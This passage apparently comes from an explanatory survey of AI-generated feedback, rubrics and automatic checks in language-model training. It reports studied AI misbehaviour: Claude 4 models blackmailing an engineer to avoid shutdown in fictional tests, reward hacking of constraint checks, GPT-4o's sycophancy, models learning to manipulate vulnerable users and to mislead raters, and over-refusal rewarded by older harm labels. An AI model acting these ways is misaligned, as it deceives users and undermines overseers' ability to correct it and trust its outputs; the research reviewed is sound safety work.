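A small human sample can also measure a judge's bias directly. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, point out that mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labeled dataset generally leaves the bias in place. They have the AI judge label the human-labeled pairs as well and use the differences to correct the training loss:

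$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}} \ell(\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z$ is the AI label, $z$ is the human label, and $N$ and $n$ are the sizes of the two sets. The weight $w$ adjusts for human-labeled answers that came from a different language model.

For example, suppose a judge labels 100,000 pairs like the one about the letter and chooses proofreading in 40% of them. People label another 1,000 pairs and choose it in 73%. Pooling the labels gives 40.3%, almost the same as the judge's 40%. If the judge also chooses proofreading in 40% of the human-labeled pairs, its bias is −33 points, and subtracting that from 40% gives 73%.

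The correction has sampling error because it is estimated from a sample of human labels. The share estimated from 1,000 human labels alone has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the judge's choices were unrelated to people's choices on the same pairs, adding the AI labels would raise the error to 2.1 points. The AI labels help when the judge usually agrees with people on individual pairs and the human labels only have to correct the remaining differences. The human sample must also include the requests that the judge misreads. If pasted letters are 1% of the prompts, 1,000 human labels cover only about ten of them.

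In experiments on sentiment, summaries and short dialogue, Xia and colleagues found that the correction beat simple mixing and did nearly as well as training on clean labels throughout. In some of these tests, a model supplied the "clean" labels because human ones were not available.

### Trusting a weak labeler when it is confident

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use a much smaller judge. They train a model with 125 million or 500 million parameters on a part of the human comparisons, usually 30%, and let it label the rest. Each pair then counts in the larger model's training according to the small model's confidence:

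$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5\big),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its scores for the answer it prefers and the one it rejects. A score gap of 1.0 gives a weight of 0.46, a gap of 3.0 gives 0.91, and a gap of 0.1 gives only 0.05.

With human labels for only 20% or 30% of the data, the larger model beat one trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, 20% still meant about 34,000 human comparisons, so the small labeler is cheap to run but not to train. The labeler is effectively a reward model, and the gain probably comes from a reward model averaging over many raters, which smooths out individual mistakes that DPO would copy directly.

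Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured success with another reward model, so the results don't show what people would prefer. Their confidence weighting nearly ignores pairs that the small model is unsure about, whereas RLTHF pays people to label some of them. Ignoring these pairs is sensible if the two answers are equally good, but the small model may also be unsure because it has seen few similar requests. In that case, the method gives little weight to the pairs from which the larger model had most to learn.

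### Judgments that experts find hard

All of these schemes assume that people can tell which answer is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that Anthropic published in August, examines judgments of AI safety research proposals, on which even experts often disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

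At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question agreed with those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A developer who bought single labels for such a task would therefore get mostly noise. Agreement across all judgments was no better after discussion, at 49%. It reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after the discussion, which were less than a fifth of the total.

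For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they drew each proposal's score at random from researchers in the opposing discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. It did 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% for pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs qualified.

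The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Selecting the cases on which a human expert was sure also favors people.

The models failed partly because they misinterpreted the task. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models gave weight to this anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions. If this figure and its overall 60% come from the same test, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing and so looks like bias. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' scores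 on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

Swapping the order of the two proposals still changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, three years after Google found the same weakness in PaLM 2. More computation helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting, but it did not consistently help the other models.

A reader of *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time might have raised their agreement, so 77% may not be the limit for experts. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 already does better when the two proposals answer different questions.

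Models do much better at research decisions when an experiment can show whether they were right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). In that setting, the model can see a poor choice in the next result and correct it without a rater.

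## Written rules, rubrics and automatic checks in place of labels

The AI judges in Google's study followed a few lines of instructions about what makes a good summary. Several methods put most of the human effort into such instructions. People write a standard once, as principles, a list of criteria or a program, and machines apply it to as many answers as training needs. This is cheap and consistent, but if the standard is based on a misreading of the request, the machines repeat the mistake every time.

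### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels of harmful answers. They used a "constitution" of short principles in plain English, 16 for each of the two training stages. Under one principle, the judge must choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

The critique-and-revise stage starts with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful. The researchers give it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Asked for help hacking a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model recommends an app. The researchers then have it criticize and rewrite its answer according to a randomly chosen principle. The new answer advises against hacking because it invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. The model criticizes and revises its answer four times for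 each prompt. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, and on ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer directly, without a critique first. Using more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores, although the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied.

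In the AI comparison stage, the model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt, and another language model chooses between them according to one randomly chosen principle. As in Google's study, its probability for each answer becomes the label. When this judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and training on them produced extreme answers. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and a label of 60% to a gap of only 0.4, so the limit kept the judge's choice but removed most of its confidence.

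For Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained the reward model on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons about harm. The method thus replaced raters where people could state the standard in general terms, but raters still judged whether an answer did what the user wanted.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, and the new models almost never evaded a question. But the workers who supplied the older labels only had to pick the less harmful answer, which rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". In the new test, workers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections if both were equally harmless. The result therefore doesn't show that AI labels beat human labels collected under the same instructions, but it illustrates a practical advantage of written principles, which a developer can revise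 without paying for new labels.

Too much training on this standard led models to misread users in a new way. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, but then consoled the user, who had only asked a question, by saying "You are valued" and offering to listen. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions, which seemed to help. Each of the 16 principles, drawn at random, was used for about 11,400 of the AI comparisons, so a flaw in one affects far more data than a careless human label, which affects a single pair.

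In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn good behavior from a single general principle. They concluded that one general principle can partly replace a long list of specific ones, but that specific principles still have value.

### A list of criteria for each prompt

Anthropic's principles applied to every prompt, while a rubric lists criteria for just one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example from medicine. A man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. Slightly shortened, with the weights that the researchers assigned to each category in training, the rubric is:

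| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to the full deficit of 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
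| Explains what the base deficit indicates | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not overlook the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A language model, GPT-4o-mini in this project, reads an answer and decides for each criterion $j$ whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose an answer calculates 780 mEq correctly but recommends giving all of it at once, which is five times the recommended dose. It could still meet the criteria for the formula, the steps, the patient's values and the base deficit, earning 2.7 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.51. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which gave the best results overall. One likely reason is that a judge giving an overall rating can score an answer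 low for a dangerous dose alone, even if it meets the other criteria, which a fixed sum doesn't allow.

The rubric stays the same during training, but the judge applies it to the policy's latest answers. Rubric scores also preserve more information than a comparison. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two rubric scores imply which answer is better, but a preference does not show which criteria either answer met.

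People did not write most of these rubrics. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them, usually with a reference answer to work from, and averaged 7.5 criteria per question. To find out what this costs in quality, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in several ways and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the criteria:

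| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates each answer against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the rubric-writing model a reference answer added about 4 points, and physicians' own rubrics did no better than the ones the model wrote with that help. In this domain, it may be a better use of experts' time to approve a good answer than to list its qualities. However, the test favors rubric training because it is also scored with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded both. In the main experiments, training on rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% over plain ratings, but improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice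 science test, by up to 7%.

The models were not good at anticipating mistakes. Removing all the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that writing useful pitfall criteria takes human intuition about how a model is likely to fail.

### Criteria taken from comparisons

Comparing real answers can reveal such failures. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points to any answer saying that limewater turns milky, whatever other errors it contains, and nothing extra for useful detail about the test. The proposed method compares pairs of candidate answers during training and adds criteria based on their differences.

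A developer can also turn existing preferences into criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer and asks for two to six specific criteria that the preferred one meets better. *CDRRM* (2026) uses similar contrasts and filters out criteria inconsistent with the original preferences. If a rater preferred the proofread letter to the explanation, such a method could produce the criterion "Corrects the letter's errors", which would apply the rater's choice to every later answer to that prompt.

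If the proofread letter was also longer, the resulting criterion could just as well be "Gives a longer answer". *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests proposed criteria by editing answers to break or meet them. In its example, a user asks which of four numbers is prime, and the proposed criterion requires two separate steps of reasoning. The method rejects this criterion because splitting the reasoning into two steps does not improve an answer that already justifies the choice in one. A model does prefer a good answer to a version edited to break the criterion, but that edit removes the answer's whole justification. The same test could remove a preference for length, but it relies on a model to judge the edited answers, and a model that misreads the request would also misjudge the criterion.

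### Checks that a program can run

Some tasks need no judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on math, programming and logic problems. A program checked final answers to math problems against the known solutions and ran code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put their reasoning and result inside the required tags.

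The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Gunjal and colleagues also used. For each problem, the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the correctness reward is the only one that varies, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the problems have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

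DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers. Meta's raters made 1.4 million comparisons for all of Llama 2. R1-Zero started without any example answers, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

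Correct answers did not make R1-Zero a good assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added example answers and a last stage of reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety:

| Test | R1-Zero | Before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
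| IFEval, constraints that a program can check | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The improvement on open-ended requests came without new human comparisons, since another DeepSeek model had labeled the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness reward. A language model also judges AlpacaEval, so a model trained on one AI judge's preferences may have an advantage on that benchmark. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model. For tasks without a reliable reward, it used human annotation to create example answers and kept reinforcement learning short.

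### Passing the check without doing the task

A program can check one part of Lambert's request for a goldfish poem in which each sentence starts with "g". It splits the text into sentences and checks that each one begins with that letter. "Go. Go. Go." would pass, although it is hardly a poem and doesn't mention a goldfish. GPT-4.5's poem began every line with "g", even where a sentence continued from the line before. Perhaps the user wanted this, but the check would also accept a poem that used "g" only at the start of sentences.

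Strong models sometimes pass a check with an answer that neglects the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request, and three AI judges rated its answer 9.33 out of 10 on average for quality. When they added the constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the constraint check but scored only 2.00 for quality.

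Training on such checks makes the problem worse. In five setups with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training raised the average share of constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. These setups included the usual KL penalty, but it was very weak.

To prevent this, Yoon and colleagues also measure how probable an answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it, and the probabilities of these two answers set a range. A new answer that meets a constraint gets a small bonus if its probability falls within the range. An answer above the range gets no reward, because repetitive text can be very probable without being good. With this method, the models met 34.6% of constraints and quality stayed at 4.59, so preserving quality meant giving up more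 than half of the gain in constraints met.

Even then, the standard for a sensible answer is the model's own earlier behavior. In the letter example, the reference model explains the letter 60% of the time, so an explanation would count as sensible even if the user wanted proofreading. The method prevents a model from abandoning its interpretation to satisfy a constraint, but it does not correct the interpretation.

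Another option is to have a program check what it can and a language model judge the rest. In *VerIF* (2025), removing the model judge lowered the score on CFBench, a test of following varied constraints, from 72% to 59%. Removing the program lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.2%. But users often want things that neither the prompt nor the program specifies. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a widely used set of checkable constraints, acknowledges that many real constraints are hard to check and that some of its own may seem contrived.

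### Can a model tell what the rubric should contain?

A rubric can cover more of the request than a program can, but whoever writes it must first decide what the request means. Suppose a user sends a letter and asks "Can you look at this?", and a model writes a rubric with the criteria "Corrects spelling and grammar" and "Keeps the writer's tone". An explanation of the letter will then score badly even if the user needed one. Although the judge applies the rubric correctly, training will make the model more likely to edit the letter instead of explaining it.

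Developers who rely on rubrics can reply that strong models now infer intentions well enough to avoid this, and some HealthBench results support them. A model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without seeing a reference answer scored 34.2%, close to the 34.8% for a model trained with physicians' rubrics. The training sets differed slightly, but the scores suggest that a strong model can already specify most of what a good medical answer should contain.

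In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap on general requests. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, and annotators wrote a rubric for each pair after seeing only the request. Model judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the preferred answer about 58% of the time, 27 percentage points below their accuracy with the human rubrics. Extra computation helped much less when the models had written the rubrics.

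The models often missed requirements that the user had not stated. Someone who asks for a walking tour for elderly people presumably needs places to rest and accessible routes. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon, even if the user doesn't ask for that. Annotators corrected these errors of interpretation in a sentence or two.

This probably happens less often in ordinary use than the 27 points suggest. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, and judges without rubrics scored only 40–47%, below chance. The judges included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and much stronger models have appeared since. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that models wrote poor rubrics without help, but fine-tuning or examples from similar prompts made their rubrics more like human ones. Similarity to human rubrics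 is only a rough guide to quality, since model-written rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment trained a model as well as physicians' rubrics did.

Better inference should solve the walking-tour problem, because the prompt contains the clue, but it can't determine what the user with the letter wants if the prompt leaves both readings open. A good rubric for that prompt would reward an answer that asks which the user wants, or one that corrects the letter and briefly explains the corrections. The model that writes the rubric therefore needs to detect when a prompt is ambiguous, and a benchmark with one approved rubric per request hardly tests this. In RubricBench, a senior reviewer even removed ambiguous criteria, which makes the benchmark more reliable but less informative about ambiguous requests.

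### Training on reasons

Rubrics and checks reward a model for what it does in a particular case. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether a model behaves better in unfamiliar cases if its training data also explains the reasons for the desired behavior. They studied a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They attribute this largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of RLHF-style chat data, while the model in the scenarios was acting on its own with tools.

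The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 machine-written examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted. The rate of misbehavior, averaged over three scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with Anthropic's reward model for human preferences worked even worse, probably because that model was itself unreliable in such situations. The researchers then had Claude write new examples under instructions that encouraged it to discuss its values. Training on these examples, in which the assistant also explained why it resisted, cut the rate to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

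Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, by now a detailed account of how Claude should act and why. Although the assistant itself faces no temptation in these conversations, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind and led to better behavior on a broader automated audit. In a crucial last step, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

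Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

No rater judged these examples one by one, so the work is good evidence that a written standard can influence behavior far beyond the cases it covers. It is weaker evidence about misread requests, because the blackmail scenarios give the model a motive to avoid a clearly right action, whereas in the letter example the model only lacks information. Training on the reasons for asking a clarifying question might help, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test that. They caution that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that the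 methods do not replace good reinforcement learning.

### The work left to people

Someone has to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs for research, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and recommended that a larger group take part in future versions. Readers can see these choices in a constitution, but not in tens of thousands of separate labels. A constitution can't cover how every principle applies to a particular request, so the model that interprets it still makes many decisions.

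Specialist subjects need experts to write criteria or reference answers, which cost more per task than ordinary comparisons. HealthBench, for example, contains about 48,000 criteria from clinicians. According to Lambert, people mostly help establish what the best models should do, and developers then use synthetic data to apply this at scale. He also notes that much of today's human work goes into writing prompts and difficult tasks, which determine what the model practices.

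People also need to audit the results by reading answers alongside the requests. Another model can do part of this, as in Anthropic's automated audit, but it may share the misreading that shaped the rubric. A developer who looks only at the share of constraints met would count "No. 0 1 2 3 4," as a success, while a person who read the request would see that the output doesn't answer it.

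## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings that rewarded flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' own ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This fault is called *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or unwarranted. User ratings seem ideal for correcting a model because the user knows what the request meant, whereas a rubric can misstate it and a paid rater can misread it. They also arrive continuously, apply to the current model's answers, and cost almost nothing.

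### The update and its withdrawal

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

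During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

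OpenAI published neither the weights of these rewards nor a comparison with a model trained without the clicks, so we don't know how much of the flattery the clicks caused. But changes that do little harm one at a time can produce flattery together. Suppose a user pastes a letter full of mistakes, and the model can either correct it or call it perfect. The combined reward is 1.0 higher for correcting, and each of three changes reduces that advantage by 0.4. If the reference model is evenly split and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy corrects the letter 99% of the time before the changes, 95% with any one of them, and 27% with all three.

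### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

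The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that had just become a reward. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, training on clicks produces a flattering model, which then scores higher on a test based on clicks.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try models early. In its shorter statement, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

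### What a click records

A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone at the moment of reading. The user with the letter may be delighted to hear that it is perfect and learn otherwise only when the recipient replies, after the rating is already in the data. The user also saw only one answer, whereas a rater who compares the praise with a corrected letter can see what the praise left out.

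*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project at Meta in more detail. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could react to an answer with a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

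In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Scores from the helpfulness and safety reward models fell, and the helpfulness score fell further at the higher weight. The tone became noticeably more bubbly. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model added endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a friendly conversation.

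The reward model predicted hearts accurately, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But even an accurate prediction of hearts is a poor measure of whether the user got help. The model scored some proper refusals low, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal.

Training on clicks could harm some users more than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found in simulations that models learned to identify the users who would reward manipulation, even when these were only 2% of users, and behaved properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show the manipulation.

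### Over-optimization and its scaling law

A reward model can also mislead training when the judgments behind it are sound, because it learns them imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with people would have taken a very large number of human labels, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* reward, as a substitute for real quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels. They then trained a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

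The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\gamma$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat them up. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\gamma$.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$.

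With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and falls back to zero when $d$ reaches 7.4, even though the proxy score keeps rising. If a better reward model lowers $\gamma$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to $d = 4.5$, so training can safely continue for longer.

Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the constants in their scaling law depend on the amount of data. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not help. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given distance from the starting model, and worked much like stopping training early. The same scaling law also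 fits DPO and similar methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing dependence on labels. They show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

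where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. The smaller of the two terms sets the gain. A developer with few labels gets nothing from letting the policy move further, and one who keeps the policy close to its start gets nothing from more labels. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, but the returns are slow. Where labels are the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%.

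Fresh labels can also raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the score rises by $\gamma d \log k$. In the example, a policy gains nothing if it reaches $d = 7.4$ in one round, but gains 5.1 if it takes four. This assumes that the constants stay the same and the distances add up, which can't hold for ever-smaller rounds. Still, it is a good theoretical argument for renewing feedback, and it fits Meta's experience of reward model drift.

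But the gold model in this experiment is right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since real labels can differ from what people want, and their setup can't capture the over-optimization that results. New rounds of labels make the reward model match the raters more closely, so if the raters reward flattery, each round trains the language model to flatter them more accurately.

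GPT-4o seems to have had mainly this second problem. If the reward model had only mispredicted users' clicks, users in OpenAI's A/B test should have liked the new version less, just as Meta's over-optimized character model lost engagement. Instead, they liked it. Continued feedback had improved the model on the wrong measure.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Paid raters may share users' taste for agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data on helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers used these features in a regression to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. However,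 raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers prepared a message from a user who believed it and three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

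Five crowdworkers judged each pair. They also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, and did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so vanity can't explain their choices. They had no internet access and sometimes could not tell which answer was true, so a majority vote may also be wrong on a hard enough question.

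### Wrong answers that look right

A model trained on the approval of people who can't check its answers may learn to persuade them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both tasks have known correct results, so the researchers could compare them with what people approved.

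The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They paid a bonus for correct judgments. For the reading task, they trained against either a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments or a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how students had checked programs in a pilot.

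| Task and training reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that its wrong answers became more convincing. The trained reading model's answers contained better invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tended to write. One of its programs passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The students spent slightly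 longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the time limits tight, but paid raters also work under time pressure, and newer models' errors are probably harder to spot.

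### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues question an assumption behind both experiments, that a rating expresses some view, even if a mistaken one. Survey research has long found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, one annotator saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave instructions for disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

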